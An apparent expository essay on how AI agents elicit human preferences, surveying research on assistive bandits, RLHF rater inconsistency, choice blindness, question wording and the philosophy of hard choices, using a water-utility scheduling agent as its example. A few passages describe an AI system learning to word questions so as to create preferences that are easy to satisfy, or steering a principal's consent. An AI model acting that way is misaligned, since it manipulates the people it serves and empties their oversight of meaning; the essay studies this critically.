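*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that people can report their preferences. A *multi-armed bandit* is a standard learning problem named after slot machines. A player repeatedly pulls one of several arms, each with its own unknown payout rate, and has to balance trying new arms against using the best one found so far. In the assistive version, the person names an arm, but a robot decides which one to pull. Only the person sees the payout, so the robot has to work out which arm is best from what the person asks for.

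The payout represents how much the person likes the result. The person therefore learns their own preferences by experiencing the outcomes, and their early requests are partly experiments.

Chan and colleagues first show that it is fairly easy to help someone who knows what they want and only occasionally slips. The robot can pull whichever arm the person has named most often, and it will make only a limited number of mistakes before settling on the best one. If the person is still learning what they want, the same rule can fail permanently. Suppose the manager tries the cheaper schedule once, in a week when a burst main brings a flood of complaints, and goes back to the old schedule. If the manager always asks for whatever has worked best so far, they may never ask for the cheaper one again. An agent that counts requests will conclude that the manager prefers the old schedule, and by complying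 it will keep both of them from finding out otherwise.

Chan and colleagues also ran simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, using five kinds of learner. When the robot had the right model of how the person learned, it improved the results of all four kinds that had room for improvement. When it assumed that the person already knew the best arm, four of the five kinds did worse than with no help. One learner usually chose the arm that had done best so far but tried a random one a tenth of the time. It gained 2.1 points with a robot that had the right model and lost nearly 4 with one that assumed settled preferences. It also lost 2.2 points with a robot that expected a different style of learning, so knowing that the person is learning is not enough.

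In one variant, the robot could either pull an arm itself or let the person choose. It learned to try all the arms first so that the person could see what each was like, then let the person choose while it watched, and finally pull the arm that the person seemed to like best. It skipped the first step when it assumed that the person already knew what the arms were like. For the pumping agent, this suggests letting the manager see a few weeks of each schedule before giving much weight to what the manager asks for.

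People who learn well alone were not always the easiest for the robot to help. One simple strategy is to stay with an arm that has just paid out and leave one that hasn't. A person using it does badly alone, because they keep abandoning good arms after bad luck. But the robot can tell from every request whether the last round went well, and with its help this learner came close to the best possible result. An agent could likewise learn more from a plain reaction to last week's schedule than from an overall verdict that mixes several weeks together.

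Chan and colleagues tested no real people, and each arm's payout rate in their model stays the same. The person has preferences from the start but doesn't know them at first, and experience does not change them. The model also fits best when people feel the results themselves, and the manager does not feel them.

*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extended the model to people with a systematic bias. The simulated person gave losses too much weight, and the robot knew the exact size of this bias. When the riskier arm was better, the person scored 82.0 alone and 84.1 with the robot, compared with 100.4 for an unbiased player. The improvement was not statistically significant. When the safer arm was better, the bias helped, and the robot's correction lowered the score from 161.4 to 159.2. Correcting for the way a question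 was framed is a similar task, but an agent won't usually know the size of the error in advance.

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that a question such as "what kind of tone do you want?" fails when the user doesn't know. They built a simulated user with a tree of wishes that runs from vague to specific. The user might begin with "a poem about an animal", realise on seeing a draft about a dog that they want a pet, and only later settle on a cat. The user can express only the wishes they have already discovered, and they discover another when the assistant shows an example that fits it or asks about it specifically.

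In one test, instructions to help users discover what they wanted made a Llama model perform worse, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users could not answer. A Qwen model with the same instructions offered concrete options and improved. Kim and colleagues also trained models with these simulated users. In a study of 75 people doing writing tasks, participants were more satisfied with a trained model and finished sooner.

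Much of the theory still assumes a person who already knows what they want. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), only the human can observe the objective, and the robot has to infer it. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the human likewise acts on a preference that the assistant cannot see.

### When there is no view to match

In both the bandit and the tree of wishes, the person has a target to discover. If the manager's values leave the two plans unranked, there is no target. The agent's 0.6 was the probability that the manager's considered view favours pressure, and without such a view it is not the probability of anything. The manager's answer can't be 70% reliable either, because there is no considered view for it to match.

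The agent could add "no considered view" as a third possibility, but it would then need to assign each plan a value in that case. Giving both plans 50 would treat them as equally good rather than unranked. The formula requires a single number for each plan, and any two numbers either rank the plans or make them equal.

The agent could get round this by calculating a question's value on several scales, such as one that gives more weight to fairness and one that gives more weight to cost. If the question is worth asking on all of them, for instance because it would reveal a missing fact, the lack of a ranking doesn't matter. If it is worth asking on some scales but not others, the agent has no rule for combining the values.

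A different problem arises if answering creates the preference. The proof that information never hurts applies only to questions that leave the utility of each plan unchanged. Suppose the manager says "pressure" because of how the agent worded the question, and from then on really does prefer pressure. If the agent judges its success by this new preference, it will score 100, and the question will seem to have been worth the full 40. The opposite wording would have led to the opposite plan and also scored 100, so the formula can't be used to choose between the wordings. An AI system trained to maximise such scores could learn to ask in whichever way produces the preference that is easiest to satisfy.

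Kim and colleagues recognise part of this problem. In their model, an assistant can bring out only wishes that the user is already disposed to have. They acknowledge that real users may form their wishes entirely during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over the result, and they leave such cases to future work. The manager's answer could still matter in those cases, since it may give the agent permission to go ahead. Without an answer, the agent still has to run the pumps somehow. But a formula that measures an answer's worth only by what it reveals can't account for the worth of permission or provide a way to choose between unranked plans.

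## How steady are the preferences people state about AI outputs?

An agent that can't tell how reliable a principal's answer is could look for evidence in the training of language models, which draws on many stated preferences about AI outputs. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or score a model's replies. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements, then use its predictions to train the first. The method assumes that each judgement reflects a stable preference. Some people have judged the same reply more than once, so researchers can check how often they agree with themselves. A person's answers can be consistent and still not match their considered view, but if two answers conflict, at least one of them doesn't match it.

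### Scoring the same reply twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeated judgements in two collections of ratings. Most RLHF datasets can't be used for this, because the same person rarely scores the same thing twice. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people used a similar scale to score how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar items that one person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

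By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated a rate for each person. The median of these rates was 36.7% in PluriHarms, close to the overall rate, but 56.4% in PRISM, nearly three times the overall rate.

The two PRISM figures probably come from different sets of pairs, although a median can also exceed an overall rate if a few steady people contribute most of the pairs. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues apply the same similarity threshold to 43,933 PRISM pairs and find 54.9% of them inconsistent. This fits the median well, though they don't say outright that they used this larger set. The average gap between scores, which they give as 23.7 points, also suggests different sets. If 547 of the 683 pairs were less than 15 points apart, the other 136 would have to average more than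 58 points to produce that gap, but the 44 of those pairs that they examined most closely averaged only 35.

Neither PRISM figure is a good estimate of how often people change their minds about the same reply. Ghafouri and colleagues matched pairs by the similarity of the users' messages, so a pair can contain two different replies to one message, and a 15-point gap may only mean that one reply was better. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the smaller set, 65 had identical replies, and in 44 of those, both replies also came from the same model.

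In each of those 44 cases, one person's scores for exactly the same thing differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and judged what had probably happened.

| Classification | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
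| Measurement artefact, such as misreading the task | 4 | 9% | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

The reply about West shows how a constructed preference can produce two scores. A reader could reasonably call it balanced or evasive, so the score depends on which description comes to mind first. The scores for the reply to "Hello" are hard to explain this way.

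These shares don't show how common each kind of response is, because Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 44 cases for being inconsistent. People may have scored many other repeated replies the same way every time. The researchers also classified the cases partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange, and they decided that nobody could have one about greetings. This helps explain why they classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or tasks. They acknowledge that a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores as no preference at all.

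### One request in two wordings

People in PluriHarms never scored the same request twice, but seven pairs of requests were close in meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of these pairs equivalent, so a steady rater should have given both requests about the same score. In 70.8% of 281 cases, people did so to within 15 points. In another 12.5% their scores were 16 to 30 points apart, and in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. The three pairs differed a good deal:

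| Subject of the two requests | Average scores | People whose scores were over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, the averages were almost equal, although more than a fifth of people gave the two wordings very different scores. Some must have thought the first wording much worse and others the second, so the differences cancelled out. This looks more like random error than an effect of wording that pushes everyone the same way.

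The reactor requests did move the group's scores in one direction, by about 15 points. One asked for steps to override the boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the other asked for a plan to maximise power output by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdowns. One person scored the first request 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this difference as a constructed preference, but someone who knows little about reactors could mistake the second request for an ordinary engineering question. Such a person might have a settled view on sabotage and simply not know that both requests described it.

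The wordings may also not have been equivalent. One of the app requests specified that nobody would exploit the weaknesses, while the other asked for detailed steps. A single researcher made these judgements, and three pairs are too few to show how sensitive people are to wording in general.

In the other four pairs, one request was meant to be worse than the other. In 7.9% of 392 cases, people scored the worse request more than 15 points less harmful. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a stray cat, but 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues say no coherent set of values could produce these scores, though they can't rule out that the person misunderstood the scale.

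### Were the raters paying attention?

Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies in stated preferences remain among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items. They add that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, which random carelessness alone would not explain. If paid raters were simply careless, the remedy would be clearer instructions and better raters.

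The first reply would be stronger with figures for the people who passed the checks. The second doesn't help much with the repeated PRISM cases, because bored raters have the least reason to concentrate on greetings, where many of the inconsistencies occurred. Ghafouri and colleagues say careless reading explains some of the scores for replies that repeated the user's message. The shift in the reactor scores is better evidence against carelessness, since careless scores should not favour one wording over the other.

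They also argue that unsteady ratings do more harm than ordinary noise. The less consistent half of raters in PluriHarms scored requests 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Leaving out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. However, this comparison measured consistency differently, by how much a person's scores varied among requests on one theme compared with their scores in general. Someone who carefully separated mild privacy requests from serious ones could count as inconsistent, so the difference may partly reflect how finely people distinguished between requests.

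### Defending a reply one did not choose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the choice-blindness experiment, in which people defend a photograph they had rejected, to ratings of AI replies. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better reply from 20 pairs. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen reply alone and asked for reasons. Four of those times, the page instead showed each person the reply they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected.

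Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so by Wu's count 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected. One participant had picked a reply explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus, the morning star. When the page swapped in the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

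Failing to object to a swap is weak evidence that these people had no preference in the first place. Nine of the 39 who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some had noticed and said nothing. Wu also counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly said that the reply was not the one they had chosen, so criticising the reply was not enough.

The reasons people wrote are more informative:

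| What the person wrote after a swap | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons that fitted the reply they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped reply | 42 | 21.0% |
| Comments too vague to match to either reply | 71 | 35.5% |
| An objection that this was not their choice | 18 | 9.0% |

More people gave reasons for the reply they had originally chosen than for the one shown after the swap. They may have written from memory without reading the page closely. Either way, they had kept something of their original judgement, so they can't all have been inventing a preference for whatever they saw. Wu had language models sort the comments and checked the results by hand, so these shares may contain some error.

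Noticing a swap mainly tests whether people remember what they picked. Someone can sincerely prefer one of two paragraphs about Columbus and forget a minute later which it was, or pick by tossing a coin and remember the result. Many of Wu's participants probably also saw little difference between the replies, since their choices agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Showing people the same pairs again a week later, without swaps, would help establish whether they had a preference. Wu proposes test-retest studies as future work.

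The 42 comments that fitted the swapped reply support the narrower conclusion that a persuasive explanation is poor evidence of a settled view. The people who wrote them gave specific reasons for a reply they had rejected, so their explanations could not have described how they chose.

The experiment doesn't show how many RLHF labels are wrong, because each swap came after the person had chosen. Wu separately trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing about 16% of the labels for a smaller model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average margin by which the model scored preferred replies above rejected ones. The usual accuracy measure fell much less, so developers could overlook a serious problem. They would still need to know how often people's choices would change on another day, which the swaps don't measure.

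An agent could swap a principal's answer by accident. Suppose the utility's manager says that the saving matters more, but the agent records the opposite in its summary. A week later the agent writes, "You preferred to protect the pressure, so I have kept the present schedule. Is that still right?" If managers behave like Wu's participants, the manager may well say yes and even add a reason. The agent should not treat that reply as independent confirmation that it recorded the first answer correctly.

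### Changing what the question asks for

Rewording a question can also change people's answers by slightly changing what the question means. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this with a driving game. The vehicle loses one point for every move and gains one for every coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned the rules, then said which short route they preferred in each pair.

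Suppose two routes are each three moves long. Route A collects two coins while driving away from the destination, and route B collects none while driving towards it. A is ahead so far, with a score of −1 to B's −3. But A is now six squares further from the destination, so if both vehicles then drive straight there, B will finish four points ahead. People could reasonably prefer A for its *partial return*, the points scored along the route, or B for its lower *regret*, which measures how far the moves fell short of the best possible decisions. If an RLHF system is built on the wrong assumption about which standard people use, it will infer the wrong preferences from their choices.

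Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit whichever standard the system assumed. They showed some groups the relevant figure beside each route and trained others to calculate it. In the simplest version, they changed only the question, from the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" to asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

| Change | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
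|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure for each route | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people to use the standard | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train them in one game, then test them in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slight, not significant |

The researchers describe the effect of changing the question as relatively small, and its size is uncertain because each group had only nine people. The effect was also hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, they asked another group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each route left the vehicle as well as the points it had scored. The shift towards considering both was too small to be statistically significant, but people moved significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions.

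These results don't show people constructing their values, because the rules of the game fixed what counted as good and everyone had learned them. The wording of the question affected how people used those values to compare two routes. Someone can give different answers to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path do you prefer?" without contradicting themselves, because the questions are different. The manager might think that the cheaper schedule worked out well last month and still consider it a bad policy. An agent that asks which schedule was "better" won't know whether the answer is about last month's outcome or the policy.

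### How an assistant presents the options

In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, Pilli and Nallur (2025) had 756 people talk with a chatbot and make a hypothetical decision about a road-safety budget, an investment or an academic job. Some people saw two options, while others also learned that one was already in place. In the neutral version of the job scenario, for example, people were offered posts at two colleges. In another version, they already worked at one and could stay or move to the other.

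Pilli and Nallur tested for *status quo bias*, a tendency to favour whatever is already in place. When people first answered a few easy yes-or-no questions, the results matched earlier studies in two of the three scenarios. When other people first did mental arithmetic and memorised the answers, the results consistently moved towards a stronger bias, but the bias was statistically significant in only one case. The study was designed to have about 42 people for each version of each scenario, which is enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could miss a small one.

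The evidence suggests that a chatbot can shift some choices by presenting one option as the status quo, perhaps more so after a tiring conversation. But when one option is a person's current job, the options really do differ, because changing jobs disrupts a person's life. Similarly, the utility already uses its present schedule, and switching has drawbacks. Leaving out which schedule is current would remove a possible source of bias but also hide a fact the manager might want to consider.

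An agent can also mark one option as recommended when it asks a question. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) draws on earlier research in which preselected and highlighted options in ordinary interfaces steered people's choices. People also adjust their behaviour when they learn what others chose, for example by reusing hotel towels or saving energy at home. The paper's own experiment tests AI agents, so it doesn't show how strongly a "recommended" label would affect a principal answering an agent's question.

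Following a recommendation can be as sensible as following the defaults that McKenzie and colleagues studied. But if the manager agrees to the current schedule only because the agent labelled it "recommended", the answer only repeats the agent's guess and gives the agent no reason to become more confident.

### From paid raters to principals

The most erratic ratings are a poor guide to how a principal would behave. Someone paid to score dozens of replies has no reason to care whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100, while the manager will get complaints from people on the hill if the pressure drops. Having something at stake should make people read the question more carefully, but it doesn't give them a view they lack. The gamblers who played for real money still contradicted themselves.

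The reply about Kanye West is a closer comparison because the rater had two reasonable standards and no fixed way to balance them, much like a manager who values both thrift and fairness. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who favours one option in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that developers can defensibly train a model on it. By the same reasoning, a manager who would answer "pressure" to three wordings out of four leans towards pressure. An agent that has heard only one reply can't tell this lean from a firm policy.

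Scores may also exaggerate how often a principal would change sides. The reply about West scored 87 and 54, both in the upper half of the scale, so a rater who only had to call it good or bad might have said "good" both times. The manager is choosing between two schedules, and moderate changes in how much they like one of them need not alter the choice. But the raters saw the complete reply, while the manager has only a short description of a schedule that has not yet run and must imagine the rest, so the wording can influence their answer more.

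Principals know things about their situation that raters don't, such as what they decided before and who complained. This should make some of their answers steadier, and the agent can compare those answers with past decisions. But principals also know that the agent will act on what they say. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators changed their judgements because they believed a system would learn from them. Similarly, a manager might say "pressure" to make the agent more cautious in future, even if they are willing to accept this particular saving.

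The agent also probably can't measure how steady its own principal's preferences are. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. A company can hide that many repeats among thousands of ratings, but a manager who answers one question a month would lose patience long before the agent had enough data. The agent would have to rely on an estimate from other principals in similar positions. The studies of raters and chatbot users don't provide one, but researchers could produce it by asking principals the same clarifying question on different days and in different wordings, while the answer could still affect the decision.

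## Can an answer settle a trade-off without reporting an earlier preference?

If a principal has no considered view, their answer cannot report one. Yet people often settle a question just by answering it. When parents who could not decide between two names tell the registrar "Rose", the baby's name is Rose, whether or not they preferred it beforehand. The manager's reply might settle the pumping schedule in a similar way, and philosophers, economists and AI researchers explain differently how it could.

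### A first step beyond existing values

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong notes in *One-step hypothetical preferences* that people have very few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone busy explaining an idea is not thinking about music, but could say what music they like if a friend asked. Armstrong therefore describes a person's preferences by how the person would react to many possible prompts.

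In his setup, a prompt makes the person think about a situation using a mental model, which consists of properties that can take different values. The manager's model might include the yearly saving, the number of weak nights and who lives on the hill. The person then judges one state in the model to be a little or a lot better than another. These judgements cover only the comparisons the person has considered.

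A prompt can be a question, an email or something on a television in the background, and the person doesn't need to answer aloud. Armstrong requires it to be short and the first such prompt in a limited period, such as a week. These limits are meant to stop an AI from changing people's values while learning about them. Nobody could test one person on every possible prompt, so the AI would have to estimate most of the reactions.

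A *one-step hypothetical* is a prompt about something the person has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong calls this a "minimum extrapolation" of the person's values. More ambitious proposals are based on what people would want if they were wiser or better informed, but a one-step hypothetical gives the same person a new problem. The agent's question about water pressure fits this description well.

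When a reader asked Armstrong whether such prompts reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, he answered that they do a bit of both. He expects the reactions to contradict each other more often than answers to familiar questions do when the wording or timing changes. But he doesn't expect the reactions to be random, and he thinks the pattern of contradictions contains information.

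Suppose the agent could estimate the manager's first reaction to twenty wordings of its question. If the cheaper plan saves £5,000 a year, the manager answers "pressure" to every wording, and if it saves £80,000, the manager always answers "saving". At £30,000, the manager answers "pressure" to twelve wordings, mostly those that mention tenants, and "saving" to the other eight. The agent would learn roughly which amounts the manager has a firm view about, and that the manager cares about both the tenants and the budget.

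The pattern still wouldn't settle the choice at £30,000. Counting twelve against eight doesn't help, because the totals depend on which wordings the agent happened to think of. Armstrong acknowledges that somebody has to deal with the contradictions, but leaves that for later work.

The same reader worried that someone might answer at random and later defend the answer. Armstrong replied that this doesn't matter for his scheme, because the AI would not carry out all these interventions. The manager, however, does receive a question, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that an answer can influence later ones. This is a reason to treat the manager's first reaction as the one the agent has influenced least, though the manager may also have thought about it least.

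### Committing to one side

In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that when people's reasons don't settle the choice between two options, people can create a new reason as well as extend their values.

Chang applies the small-improvement argument to someone who finds neither a lemon sorbet nor an apple pie tastier, and who still finds neither tastier after whipped cream improves the pie. The two desserts were therefore not equally tasty originally. Chang uses desserts because people have authority over what tastes better to them, so their failure to rank the two is hard to attribute to ignorance.

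The manager has no such authority over what is fair to the people on the hill. Chang answers that people can be sure enough for practical purposes, as when someone on the way to work is confident enough not to go back and check that the kitchen lights are off. She adds that people need more confidence when more is at stake, so the manager would need more than someone choosing a dessert would.

Chang does not conclude that the options are incomparable. She says they are *on a par*, which means that there is a real difference in value between them but it favours neither. This can happen when two options are very different in kind but similar in overall value, like a career in law and one in philosophy. She links each way in which options can relate to a different response:

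| Relation between the options | Is there a difference in value? | Does it favour one option? | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes | Choose the better one |
| Equally good | No, the difference is zero | No | Pick either |
| On a par | Yes | No | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| Incomparable | No comparison is possible | No | Plump for one |

Chang takes the idea of *picking* from a 1977 paper by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. A shopper who wants one of two identical tins of soup has no reason to take the left one rather than the right one, but it is rational to take it. *Plumping* is also arbitrary, but Chang places it outside reason because the person has reached no conclusion about how the options compare.

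If the two pumping schedules are equally good, the agent could toss a coin, and the manager's choice would be no better than the result of the toss. If the schedules are on a par rather than equally good, tossing a coin would take away the manager's chance to commit to one.

In Chang's sense, a person commits by putting themselves behind some feature of an option. Someone choosing between philosophy and law might commit to intellectual excitement and thereby come to have most reason to choose philosophy, while another person in the same position might commit to financial security and come to have most reason to choose law. Neither has discovered an existing preference or made a mistake. Chang calls these new reasons *will-based* and those that don't depend on the person's will *given*. Will-based reasons can decide the matter only when the given reasons leave the options on a par, so a manager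 could not make dry taps acceptable by committing to thrift.

Joseph Raz argues that someone who finds a pear and a banana incomparable can rationally choose the pear simply because they want it. Chang objects that if wanting the pear is relevant, it should have counted in the original comparison, and if it is not, Raz has changed the question. Her own account avoids this objection only if a commitment creates a reason that did not exist when the person compared the options.

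A commitment also differs from a promise because it doesn't depend on anyone else accepting it. The person can withdraw it a moment later, although what they did in the meantime may have consequences. People don't have to commit, and Chang thinks it is also rational to *drift*, for example by going to law school because it will please one's parents, without standing behind that reason.

The reply "pressure" could therefore express a commitment or drift. A manager who gives a one-word answer between two meetings has probably drifted, while one who says "I won't have the same streets lose out every time" sounds more like someone making a commitment.

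Many philosophers doubt that parity exists. In a later chapter, Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is compatible with "better" simply being vague, as "tall" is. She also relies on a *chaining argument*, which starts with two options that people can clearly compare and changes one of them in small steps, none of which seems big enough to make the options incomparable. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) replies that if comparability is vague, this resembles the old argument that removing one grain never destroys a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. If comparability is precise, he says, the chaining argument either assumes its conclusion or fails to persuade anyone who doubts it.

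Even if parity exists, Chang's account fits the manager's case imperfectly. Her examples are personal choices about careers, partners and hairstyles, in which commitment helps make people who they are. The manager is spending the utility's money, and it is unclear how a private act of will could give the utility a reason. A written policy would be a closer equivalent, since colleagues could see it and it would outlast the manager.

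### Permission without evidence

A manager who answers without making a deliberate choice may still have the right to decide. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of AI systems that take the initiative, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) separate this right from what the answer reveals.

In their model, an agent can stay silent, ask, assist or act, and it keeps two records. One is its *belief*, a set of probabilities about the user's situation, including their goals and preferences. The other is a *permission ledger*, which lists the actions the user has authorised, what they apply to, their purpose and when the permission expires. Anything the user does can change the belief, but the ledger follows a stricter rule:

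new ledger = K(old ledger, agent's action, verified permission event).

K is a fixed procedure for updating the ledger. A permission event is a reply in which the user gives consent, changes its scope or withdraws it, and the system must verify that the reply does so. Accepting a suggestion does not by itself count. The agent may believe that the user would be willing to give permission, but it cannot treat that belief as permission. Permission limits which actions are open to the agent, so a large expected benefit cannot make up for not having it.

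Suppose the manager says, "I'm always glad when we save money." The agent has learned something about the manager's values but has no new authority. If the manager instead says, "I can't tell which is better. Run the cheaper schedule until the end of March," the answer has almost no value as information about which plan is better, but it authorises the agent to take a particular action until a set date.

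An answer to "Which matters more?" falls between these two. "Saving" expresses an opinion but doesn't specify which schedule to run or how weak the pressure may become, so an agent that treats it as permission for any schedule that saves money is reading too much into it.

Tang and colleagues' rule is part of their model's design, not an experimental finding. It leaves open whether permission binds when the manager would have refused a differently worded request. The system can verify that the manager said yes, but this doesn't show what produced the answer.

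There is a good argument that such permission is still binding. Every request has to be worded somehow, and if permission were void whenever another wording would have changed the answer, people could hardly authorise anything they had not already thought about. Hospitals accept a patient's consent after a doctor quotes an operation's survival rate, even though some patients might have refused if they had heard the death rate instead.

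One objection is that permission is supposed to leave the decision with the principal, but if the wording determined the reply, whoever chose the wording may have made the decision. The strength of this objection depends on what the agent knew. An agent that chose a wording because it predicted that wording would get a yes has made the decision itself, even though the principal formally approved it. If the agent used an ordinary wording without expecting it to matter, it has not taken the decision away from the principal. If it later discovers that another wording would have reversed the reply, it has good reason to tell the principal before relying on that reply again.

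A false statement is a more serious problem than unlucky wording. If the agent records an answer wrongly and the manager confirms the mistaken record, the confirmation rests on the agent's error and should not count as permission, even if the agent did not mean to deceive anyone.

Permission also covers only what the manager has the right to decide. The manager cannot waive a legal minimum for water pressure, and the manager's permission doesn't mean that the people on the hill have consented.

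### Judgements that deserve respect

Economists face a related problem when they assess whether a policy makes people better off. They traditionally assume that people are the best judges of their own well-being, that stable preferences govern those judgements, and that people choose what they think will benefit them. In a 2016 article, Douglas Bernheim rejected the assumption of stable preferences but kept modified versions of the other two.

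Bernheim thinks people combine the different parts of their experience only when they have to. Someone may be worried about money, pleased with their work and annoyed by a mosquito bite without having any overall sense of well-being. If somebody asks how they are, they weigh these things and construct an answer on the spot. He calls "true preferences" a fiction, though one that may be useful in models of behaviour.

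He nevertheless thinks these constructed judgements usually deserve respect, because people are judging their own lives and nobody else can observe their experience directly. He makes an exception for misunderstandings. In his example, Norma chooses a yellow box over a red one because she thinks the yellow box contains bananas. It actually contains pears, and the red box contains apples, which she likes less than bananas but more than pears. Her judgement about fruit is sound, so an economist can disregard her choice of box without claiming to know better than she does what she should like.

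When the remaining judgements conflict, Bernheim doesn't try to decide which is right. He calls one option *unambiguously* better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the price someone would accept for an object ranges from $3 to $5 depending on the frame, Bernheim concludes only that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

This method, applied to the twenty wordings, favours pressure when the saving is £5,000 and the cheaper plan when it is £80,000. It does not settle the choice at £30,000. Armstrong would still want to reconcile the conflicting reactions, whereas Bernheim is prepared to leave the matter unresolved. Bernheim's reason for respecting people's judgements is weaker here, because the manager is largely judging what is good for other people.

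Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and then reconstructing what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They think this branch of economics relies on an implausible picture of the mind, in which a psychological shell gets in the way of a perfectly rational agent inside each person.

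In a 1998 experiment, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose towards the end of the working day, when most of them were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch. Being hungry today is a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week, but that doesn't show that a healthy snack was the correct choice, or that the workers had a hidden preference for one.

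In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden accepts that Bernheim avoids this picture when he leaves conflicts unresolved, but thinks it returns when Bernheim decides which choices are mistakes. In an experiment by Bernheim and two colleagues, people valued the same investment twice, once described by its final payout and once by its rate of return. If someone gave different values and did not understand compound interest, the researchers treated the value based on the payout as correct.

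Sugden objects that these are two ways of describing the same investment, and neither is more correct than the other. An ordinary investor may not first work out the payout and then decide what it is worth to them, so there may be no separate factual belief for an economist to correct. According to Sugden, Bernheim replies that he corrects only errors of fact or logic, and assumes only that investors care about how much they pay and receive. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, argues that Sugden's alternative also has limitations. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, suggests that the idea of reconstructing preferences doesn't need an inner rational agent if it relies on structural rationality (how a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how they reason).

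The agent could face the same problem when it describes the pressure. It might say that the pressure will fall by 20%, or that a bath will take about 11 minutes to fill instead of 10. If the manager rejects the plan after the first description but accepts it after the second, someone using Bernheim's method would look for a misunderstanding, such as not knowing how pressure affects flow. His approach seems more convincing here than with the investments, because residents care about how long their baths take to fill, not about the reading on a pressure gauge.

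Sugden's broader claim, that people's sense of what matters in life may depend on context just as much as their choices do, is harder to answer. The philosopher Johanna Thoma proposes defining someone's underlying preferences as those they would reach by reasoning well from their current interests, which is close to the idea of a considered view. Sugden replies that those interests may also shift with passing cues. If so, the manager could reflect carefully for a week and still reach a conclusion that depends on where the reflection started.

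Sugden would rather judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. A 30-year-old choosing a pension can see that a larger one is better without knowing what they will want to buy at 70. This standard works for pensions because more money leaves more options open, but it helps less when a manager is choosing between a saving for some people and better pressure for others.

### A different target for AI systems

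If people construct preferences from their values, an AI that tries to satisfy preferences may have the wrong aim. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument against what it calls the *preferentist* approach, which includes the idea that an AI aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.

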